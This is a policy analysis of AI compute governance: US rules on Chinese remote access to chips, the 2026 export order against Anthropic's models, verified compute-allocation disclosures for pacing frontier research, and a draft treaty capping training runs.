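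- Computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, needs no licence if the exporter files a report. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

The rule separately requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only preapproved companies.

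#### What 12 million TPP can do

On the same assumptions as before, the limit converts into a training run in a few steps:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s
- 760 × 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second
- 3 × 10^17 × 8.64 million seconds in 100 days ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

A Chinese company renting just under the limit could therefore reach about a quarter of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in 100 days. It could match the reported training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in about four and a half months, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double how much training the limit allows.

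The limit is less than half the size of the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption. It would stop anyone from renting a frontier-scale cluster at one site, but would still allow experiments, small models, fine-tuning and serving a modest number of users.

Splitting the work between sites does not necessarily avoid the limit, because BIS counts data centres that share resources or workloads as a single pool. Lawyers differ on whose use counts. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to compute for a single restricted company, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) seems to apply it to the combined access of all such companies at the site. Ten Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would be within the limit on Katten's reading and far above it on WilmerHale's.

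### Evidence on renting, smuggling and enforcement

Rented chips provide a large part of China's AI compute, though estimates of the share are rough. ChinaTalk estimates that they made up about a fifth of it in November 2026, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April it had put the overall share at more than a third. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects the share to be a quarter by the end of 2026.

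Rented computing is also concentrated in a few places, which should help enforcement. Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. Inspectors could visit all three in a day, but they would still have to find out who was using the chips and what for.

The evidence on smuggling is patchier. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to be exported to China. If DePue is right, these companies must have rented or smuggled the chips, but his analysis can't show which.

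The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing to Chinese firms and that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, a total that covers all its purchases, whether or not the chips reached China. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and carried out site checks with the Singapore police, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Justice Department has since taken over the case, which is now criminal. As of mid-November 2026, Commerce had not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

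More than two years is a long time in this field. OpenAI's compute grew more than sixteenfold between 2023 and 2025, according to the Epoch AI estimates given earlier. An exporter may eventually lose its access to American technology, but by then its customers could have trained several generations of models.

Political events also raise doubts about enforcement. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. ChinaTalk reports that Trump successfully pressed the board to reinstate him about a week after the rule came out, and sees this as a reason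 to wonder whether Commerce will enforce the rule.

Enforcement has nevertheless had some effect. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November after US officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have roughly doubled China's overseas compute, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Licensing works best in cases like these, where a large, visible company seeks approval first.

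Host countries could fill some of the gaps. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Bills in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track chips directly, and proposals for international agreements also include direct tracking.

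The exemption for recommender systems is harder to police. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance needs a lot of computing to recommend videos, but the same chips could train a language model. To tell these uses apart, BIS would have to verify what the chips are running, which customer records don't show.

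### Are the controls worth it?

Supporters mainly want to preserve an American lead, which ChinaTalk measures as the delay before Chinese companies reach a given amount of frontier compute. In ChinaTalk's model, blocking another 10 percentage points of China's rented compute adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. The share blocked depends on the rule's legal scope, how many licences BIS grants and how much compute leaks through intermediaries.

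Suppose the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS approves a fifth of that, and a quarter of the remainder leaks. The rule would then stop 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 57%, of rented compute, for a delay of about six months. If a broad reading of the recommender exemption cut coverage to 50%, the rule would stop only 30%, for a delay of a little over three months. These percentages are invented and matter less than the range of results, which makes implementation about as important as the text of the rule.

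ChinaTalk expects China to lag less in capability than in compute, because Chinese developers can learn from published work, distil American models or steal their parameters. Serving a copied model to millions of people still takes compute, though, and the limit is low enough to affect that too.

Huang has argued that the United States would benefit from selling more chips to China. The usual reasoning is that sales fund American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, while restrictions give Huawei a protected market. Huawei's growth gives this some support, although the Chinese government has its own reasons to favour domestic chips and might do so even if the United States lifted every control. The argument is also weaker for rented computing, since Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad largely because they can't get enough good ones at home.

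Other objections concern the rule's compliance burden and legal basis. Companies in allied countries must do much more checking. The rule also tightens approval of chip designers, and Holland & Knight expects this to disrupt Israeli designers without existing approval immediately. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the statutory authority to regulate computing as a service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers in this area. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law, and a court may ask why BIS sought a power it now says it already has.

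### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Five months before the rule on rented computing, Commerce used export controls against another service, an AI model. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. A closely related model, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations.

On 12 June 2026 Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives these terms, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply and could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for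 everyone.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. BIS had often sent such letters to chip exporters. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, this letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The regulation was an odd choice because it concerns only certain countries, while the order covered the citizens of every foreign country.

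It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the parameters or source code. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract some of the technology from the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person could partly reconstruct the code. Lawfare was more favourable, calling the legal framework plausible on its face. A customer sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later.

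On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

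Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had in effect created an arbitrary licensing regime for frontier models. Lutnick gave this some support when he said that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with the government.

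The charge is legally overstated. Under an executive order of 2 June, agencies were to design a voluntary review of new models, and no rule required developers to get approval before a release. Commerce issued its order after Fable 5 was public, so the order was closer to a product recall than to a pre-release approval requirement.

In practice, though, a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product in an evening has a strong reason to ask the government first. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes the result as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of export controls. For the few companies at the frontier, this framework probably works much like a licence, but without published criteria, a deadline for a decision or a clear way to appeal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly criticises the settlement, which the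 two sides negotiated privately and which gives the next developer no guidance.

Commerce acted on a report about what one model could do once someone got around its safeguards, not on training compute. The only US licence tied to a model's training compute had gone unenforced since May 2025.

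## Company reports of how computing power is used

Granting an export licence or checking a training total doesn't show an official how a company is using the chips it already has. In November 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). Frontier AI companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses, and outside auditors would check the figures.

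The group wants VCAD, which would not restrict anything by itself, as groundwork for "pacing". *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay the development of AIs of a given capability level.

### Calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Institute for Progress reads the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research and development (R&D), that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. The main fear is a feedback loop, often called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better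 AI systems faster than people can check them.

The signers left the details open. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested some. The US government could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. In September, Anthropic's chief executive also argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up.

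On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. None of these layers covers how a company divides its compute, and the signers did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

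A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment examines the wording of the companies' pact in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, but the only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. The former official judges such an agreement by whether it is effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. VCAD would help with verification and monitoring, but someone would still have to enforce the result.

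The Institute for Progress is more cautious about pacing than the letter's signers. It calls the term vague and proposes an "if-then" version. Policymakers would work out which kinds of automated AI R&D pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff towards serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. Research below the thresholds would continue at full speed.

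Evidence is mixed on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. The Institute for Progress noted in August that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

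### From job logs to a public report

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out VCAD in four steps.

**Logging.** The company records every job on its chips in a database, with the chip type, the time window and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). One of their sample entries is a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of 1,000 chips running for four days. The other details depend on the kind of job:

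- Research jobs carry the owner's name, the code and the datasets, with links to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents it started in turn.
- Inference jobs carry the user's access key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. The company also keeps the transcript, unless the customer has a no-retention agreement.
- Monitoring jobs, in which one model checks another's work, point to the job they are checking.

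AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Typical examples are experimenting with algorithms, generating or filtering training data, training better models, and running inference to support this work. The company converts the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, adds them up and estimates how much of its fleet sat idle.

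The company would publish the share of its computing power that goes to each use, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it classed as non-capabilities research. Dean and Larsen would first put the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move it to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial filings.

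A third-party auditor checks the report. Lifland divides this job into two parts, confirming that the compute the auditor can see is allocated as claimed and that there is no other compute. These correspond to the two ways of cheating that Baker and colleagues identified, lying about declared chips and leaving chips out.

### What a cap on research would do

Once a company can prove how it divides its compute, it can promise to keep capabilities work below a given share. Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate this with a made-up company that cuts this share from 66% to 20%. The 66% includes a small amount of customer inference that the company later trains on.

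| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If this company had a million H100-equivalents, the number used for capabilities work would fall from 660,000 to 200,000, so researchers would have to run fewer experiments and smaller training runs. The number used to serve customers would rise from 210,000 to 520,000, giving them about two and a half times as much service.

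This could be good business in the short run, since Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. But extra revenue can buy extra chips, and a cap on research's share of compute still lets research grow as total compute grows. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year between 2023 and 2025, according to the Epoch AI estimates given earlier. At that rate, a company that cut the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20% would be back to its original amount of research compute in about ten months.

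Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast AI-driven progress, by about a year. Fleet growth at the same rate would take almost 13 months to offset a cut from 66% to 15%. Their estimate therefore looks reasonable, although research speed doesn't rise in proportion to compute. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable.

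The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant cap also slows progress at the wrong time. Most of the delay comes while models are still relatively weak, whereas the group would prefer it later, when the risks are higher and more capable AIs could help with safety research. Its preferred system would ultimately limit the risk each company may take, as judged by outside assessors, but such a limit depends far more on the assessors' judgement than a limit on compute share does.

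The usual objection to limiting how much compute US companies spend on capabilities is that China would catch up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. If US companies spent 20% of their compute on capabilities and Chinese companies spent 66%, the United States would still have about 2.7 times as much compute for capabilities. However, this comparison treats each country as one developer, and Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its compute while American companies could not.

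ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so giving up a large share of compute means losing less capability than one might expect. That makes a compute cap easier for the leading country to accept, but also less effective at slowing AI development.

### Does every restriction need this accounting?

Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on AI R&D, short of switching off the chips, needs VCAD to verify it, including rules that never mention compute. A company could do whatever a rule forbids on chips that nobody is watching, or turn off a required safeguard on part of its fleet.

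Two commitments Anthropic announced on 30 November are useful test cases. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on improving future models in the first 14 days after training.

The 14-day wait supports Lifland's argument, because verifying it would require most of what VCAD would provide. An auditor would have to tell AI research apart from other internal work and confirm that none of that research used the new model. The auditor would also need to know that no outside firm was doing the research and sending back the results, and that no chips were missing from the logs.

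An auditor could check the pretraining delay with much less information. Beam's pretraining occupied 6,144 chips for about three weeks, and a job of that size is hard to overlook in a known data centre. The auditor would need a full list of the company's clusters and access to information about the largest jobs, but would not have to judge whether thousands of small experiments counted as capabilities work.

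Less formal checks may also work. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that interviews with whistleblowers and protections for them might be enough to verify how a company allocates its computing power, if the government imposed harsh enough penalties. Lifland says that VCAD is "necessary (or at least highly desirable)" for verifying the restrictions, and that the group has medium confidence in this. That claim seems too broad, because almost any restriction needs a reliable inventory of chips, but only rules about research itself need the full breakdown by purpose.

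A restriction can also be too weak to matter even if auditors verify it perfectly. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days but adopted one of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improvement might take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Anthropic's waits would then total 84 days.

### The software overhang

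Lifland thinks delaying only large training runs would be much less effective than also slowing the rest of AI research. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms and data during the delay, and the unused improvements would accumulate into a "software overhang". Competitors could steal these improvements before the next run, and capabilities could jump once regulators approved it.

Suppose better software each year halves the compute needed for a given capability. After a two-year delay, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 4 × 10^26. If a compute cap had slowed software progress to half its normal rate, the same run would achieve what had previously taken 2 × 10^26.

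The main reason for doubt is that AI progress also helps produce further progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* observes that better models bring in revenue, investment, talent and data. A long pause would weaken all of these, so researchers might make less progress during it than a simple extrapolation suggests. Some ideas can also be shown to work only at full scale, which a ban on large runs would prevent. But revenue is less of a constraint than it used to be. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and companies would keep earning money from existing models during a pause.

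Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to settle the question. The company says the delay let it move staff to security and monitoring work, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its researchers may still have run as many capabilities experiments as before. A published compute allocation would show whether they did.

Capping research compute creates a different kind of overhang. The company in the example could raise capabilities work from 20% back to 66% of its fleet as soon as the cap ended, more than tripling its research compute. The AI Futures Project warns that the collapse of an international agreement could likewise leave a lot of compute available for a very fast takeoff. It also notes that companies under a full pause might generate training data and save it for later.

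Spare chips seem less dangerous than spare algorithms because algorithms, unlike data centres, can be copied and sent to a competitor. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also favours limits on internal R&D compute over six-month training pauses, data-centre moratoriums and token taxes.

### Difficulties in classifying and counting

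In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that technical ambiguities in accounting could create loopholes in laws based on compute or cost. They want accounting standards that companies can't easily game, that work the same way everywhere, and that don't discourage companies from reducing risks.

#### Capabilities or safety?

Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition of capabilities research. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as work outside it can't do much to improve models. Their broad definition makes it harder to relabel capabilities work as safety work, but it also puts useful safety research under the cap if it happens to improve models. Casper and colleagues want to avoid this sort of discouragement to safety research.

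The AI Futures Project's August proposal almost entirely avoided the need to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Companies could count research towards the 25% safety minimum only if they published the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities work would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them.

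VCAD relies more on spot checks. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category, a sample of 30 projects, weighted by compute, would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance falls to 45%, though repeated reports would raise it. Readers would also have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's own description.

#### Idle chips

Idle chips include spares, machines down for repair and new racks not yet in use. In the example they are 7% of the fleet, or 70,000 H100-equivalents out of a million. At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days, so an auditor needs evidence that they are off. Power readings should help, since a busy chip draws far more electricity than an idle one.

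#### Rented chips

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. Anthropic alone has deals with at least eight suppliers and also buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds its supply. An auditor would have to combine records from all the suppliers, but their invoices would provide evidence from outside the AI company.

It is harder to account for work that another firm does on its own chips, such as generating training data for the company. Outside compute and misclassified research are among the problems that worry Dean and Larsen most, because both can arise without anyone deliberately lying. They want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither. Undeclared data centres are a larger problem between states, and a later section covers them.

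#### Private customer data

Some customers have agreements that the AI company won't keep their prompts or the answers. The auditor can still see the access key, the model and the number of tokens, but can't read the conversation to confirm that it was ordinary customer use. Technical proofs that a workload is inference (covered in a later section) could help, but the company might still use the output for training.

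AI systems could do some of the checking where customers allow it. The AI Futures Project points out that a company can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory after the check, which it can't do with a human auditor.

#### Different kinds of chip

The share of computing power that a company reports for each use depends on how it converts its chips into a common unit. Suppose it uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H20 to serve customers. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but about 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Research then accounts for 87% of the company's computing power measured by arithmetic speed, but 46% measured by memory bandwidth.

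Real fleets also mix chip types, though that example is extreme. Anthropic uses or has ordered chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If companies published their conversion ratios, as Dean and Larsen propose, readers could redo the calculation. A regulator would probably also need to set the ratios in advance, or a company could meet a cap by changing them.

### How accurate could an audit be?

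Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a binding cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even against significant efforts to cheat. This estimate comes from their own analysis of possible attacks and countermeasures, not from a trial audit. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

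Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. If the 6% means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might be using 26%, or 30% more than it claimed. At the growth rate used above, that is about two months of growth, which would weaken a cap but not defeat its purpose.

The same error would be far too big for a ban on large training runs, because six per cent of a million H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in 48 days.

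A VCAD auditor would also need to see research code, datasets and job logs, which are among the things a company most wants to keep secret. Anthropic, and later OpenAI, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators are not getting all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

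Even a well-informed auditor could miss deception by executives, or a staff conspiracy that the executives don't know about. Dean and Larsen still expect a disclosure requirement to prompt a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure their reports were true.

### What companies have published

No company appears to have published a VCAD report by early December 2026. The closest thing is Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, which gives some of its compute spending in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses it to estimate the split for the first half of 2026:

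- Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure.
- Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of this, or $2.38 billion.
- Free use of Claude accounted for at most another $640 million.
- Training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.93 billion, or 66%.

A year earlier, training, research and internal use had taken at least 52%. Their share therefore seems to have risen while Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold.

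The 66% happens to match the starting point in Larsen and Dean's example, but it combines capabilities research with safety research and all other internal use, and it counts dollars rather than chip-hours. Short-term compute usually costs more per unit, so a change in how Anthropic buys compute could shift the shares even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic also doesn't explain in the filing how it decides what goes to research and what goes to customers.

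The law may not require companies to publish much more any time soon. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to share more about how far they have automated their research, but would limit legal mandates for public disclosure to risk management. Their version of pacing would still move compute away from dangerous research once a company crossed a threshold, and to check this the government would need to know how much compute that research had been using.

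## A draft treaty that caps training runs

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, would stop the development of frontier AI, possibly for decades, rather than slow it as pacing would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the text and a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. They don't expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

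### The limits on training

The EU and US state thresholds only give developers extra duties. The draft treaty would make training above a set amount illegal. Article II defines three limits:

- New training runs may not exceed 10^24 FLOP.
- Post-training runs may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Post-training normally means training that follows a model's pretraining, but the draft also includes all further training of models that existed before the treaty.
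- Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval in advance. Smaller runs don't.

A developer that wants to train a model using 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can demand copies of the model or pause the run if the model shows worrying capabilities.

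The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and the parameters of many were public. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they could prevent large modifications. At six operations per parameter per token, the limit would let the owner of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B train it on about 41 billion more tokens. The draft applies this limit to each run and doesn't specify whether successive runs on one model count together, although inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP.

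People could keep using existing models on monitored chips. The technical body could also exempt activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

### Why the ban starts below existing models

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would forbid retraining either model from scratch. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly but, like the EU, use compute as a stand-in. They chose a cap that seemed safe with 2025 training methods and left some margin for better ones.

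Arms control has precedents for setting limits below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

### From clusters to limits

Scher and colleagues assume that violators would train in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. For a cluster of 1,000 H100s, that gives:

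- 1,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 peak operations a second × 0.5 ≈ 10^18 FLOP per second
- 10^22 ÷ 10^18 = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, to reach the approval limit
- 10^24 ÷ 10^18 = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the ban

Under the 16-bit, 40% assumptions used earlier, each step would take about two and a half times as long. The table gives the times for other clusters and the target date for registering each size.

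| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The registration dates roughly follow the times in the fourth column, so authorities would reach most clusters at about the time those clusters could finish a banned run. But the largest clusters could finish one before inspectors arrived.

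### Which chips come under control

The treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links that carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. Few individuals own that much hardware, and a smaller cluster would need more than two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

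Article V gives states 120 days to locate all such clusters and bring them into declared, monitored sites. This is more ambitious than the authors' own schedule, which allows two years for the smallest ones. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. States would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Monitors would track new chips from the factory onwards. If inspectors couldn't verify what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

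The cluster limit is vulnerable to distributed training, which splits one run across several sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers could arrange their hardware to avoid registration while still training at frontier scale. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, so that an unregistered cluster could hold fewer chips if each had more memory. MIRI estimates that the added limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites, making the run much easier to detect.

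### The case for a halt

Scher and colleagues start from many experts' view that AI has around a 10% chance of causing human extinction. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Governments don't accept risks of this size in fields such as nuclear power. Scher and colleagues also doubt that developers will solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, before someone builds ASI.

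One country can't gain much time by stopping alone. The authors estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

They want to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model because a finished one is easy to steal and needs few chips to run. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, so authorities would have to monitor inference as well, even on small clusters.

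This is a good argument for acting early, but it also means the treaty may already be too late. The paper's view in August 2025 was that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of ASI through inference alone. METR has since found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, which makes that view harder to accept. If today's models can do much of the research needed for more dangerous ones, the paper's own reasoning implies that it is no longer safe to let people run today's models freely.

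The authors concede that the treaty would have major drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments could abuse the new powers of surveillance. The authors still consider the treaty better than racing towards ASI. Their judgment depends heavily on the 10% estimate and on how long alignment will take. They admit that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't think anyone can be confident that five years would be enough.

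### Better algorithms and the ban on research

Better algorithms would weaken the treaty's limits just as they weaken the EU's threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in about four years. At the highest rate, that drop would take just over 13 months. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train the model in a week without asking for approval.

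The technical body could lower the limits, and it would test models trained with approval to see whether capabilities were rising. But lower limits would require searching for smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.

The authors therefore want to restrict research too, although they call this "normally a bad idea". Article VIII covers:

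- methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- distributed training methods that would help developers avoid monitoring
- better AI chips and better ways to make them

The technical body would allow some of this work under monitoring and ban the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general capabilities.

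#### How much time would a research ban buy?

Scher (2026) guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the four years above would become about 42, and the 13 months about 11 years. This calculation is very rough. AI systems could replace some of the missing researchers, and the most determined people would be the most likely to carry on.

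Controls on chips would miss a lot of this research. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones, so violators would often need to test theirs at a larger scale, where they would be easier to detect.

#### Can anyone define and police it?

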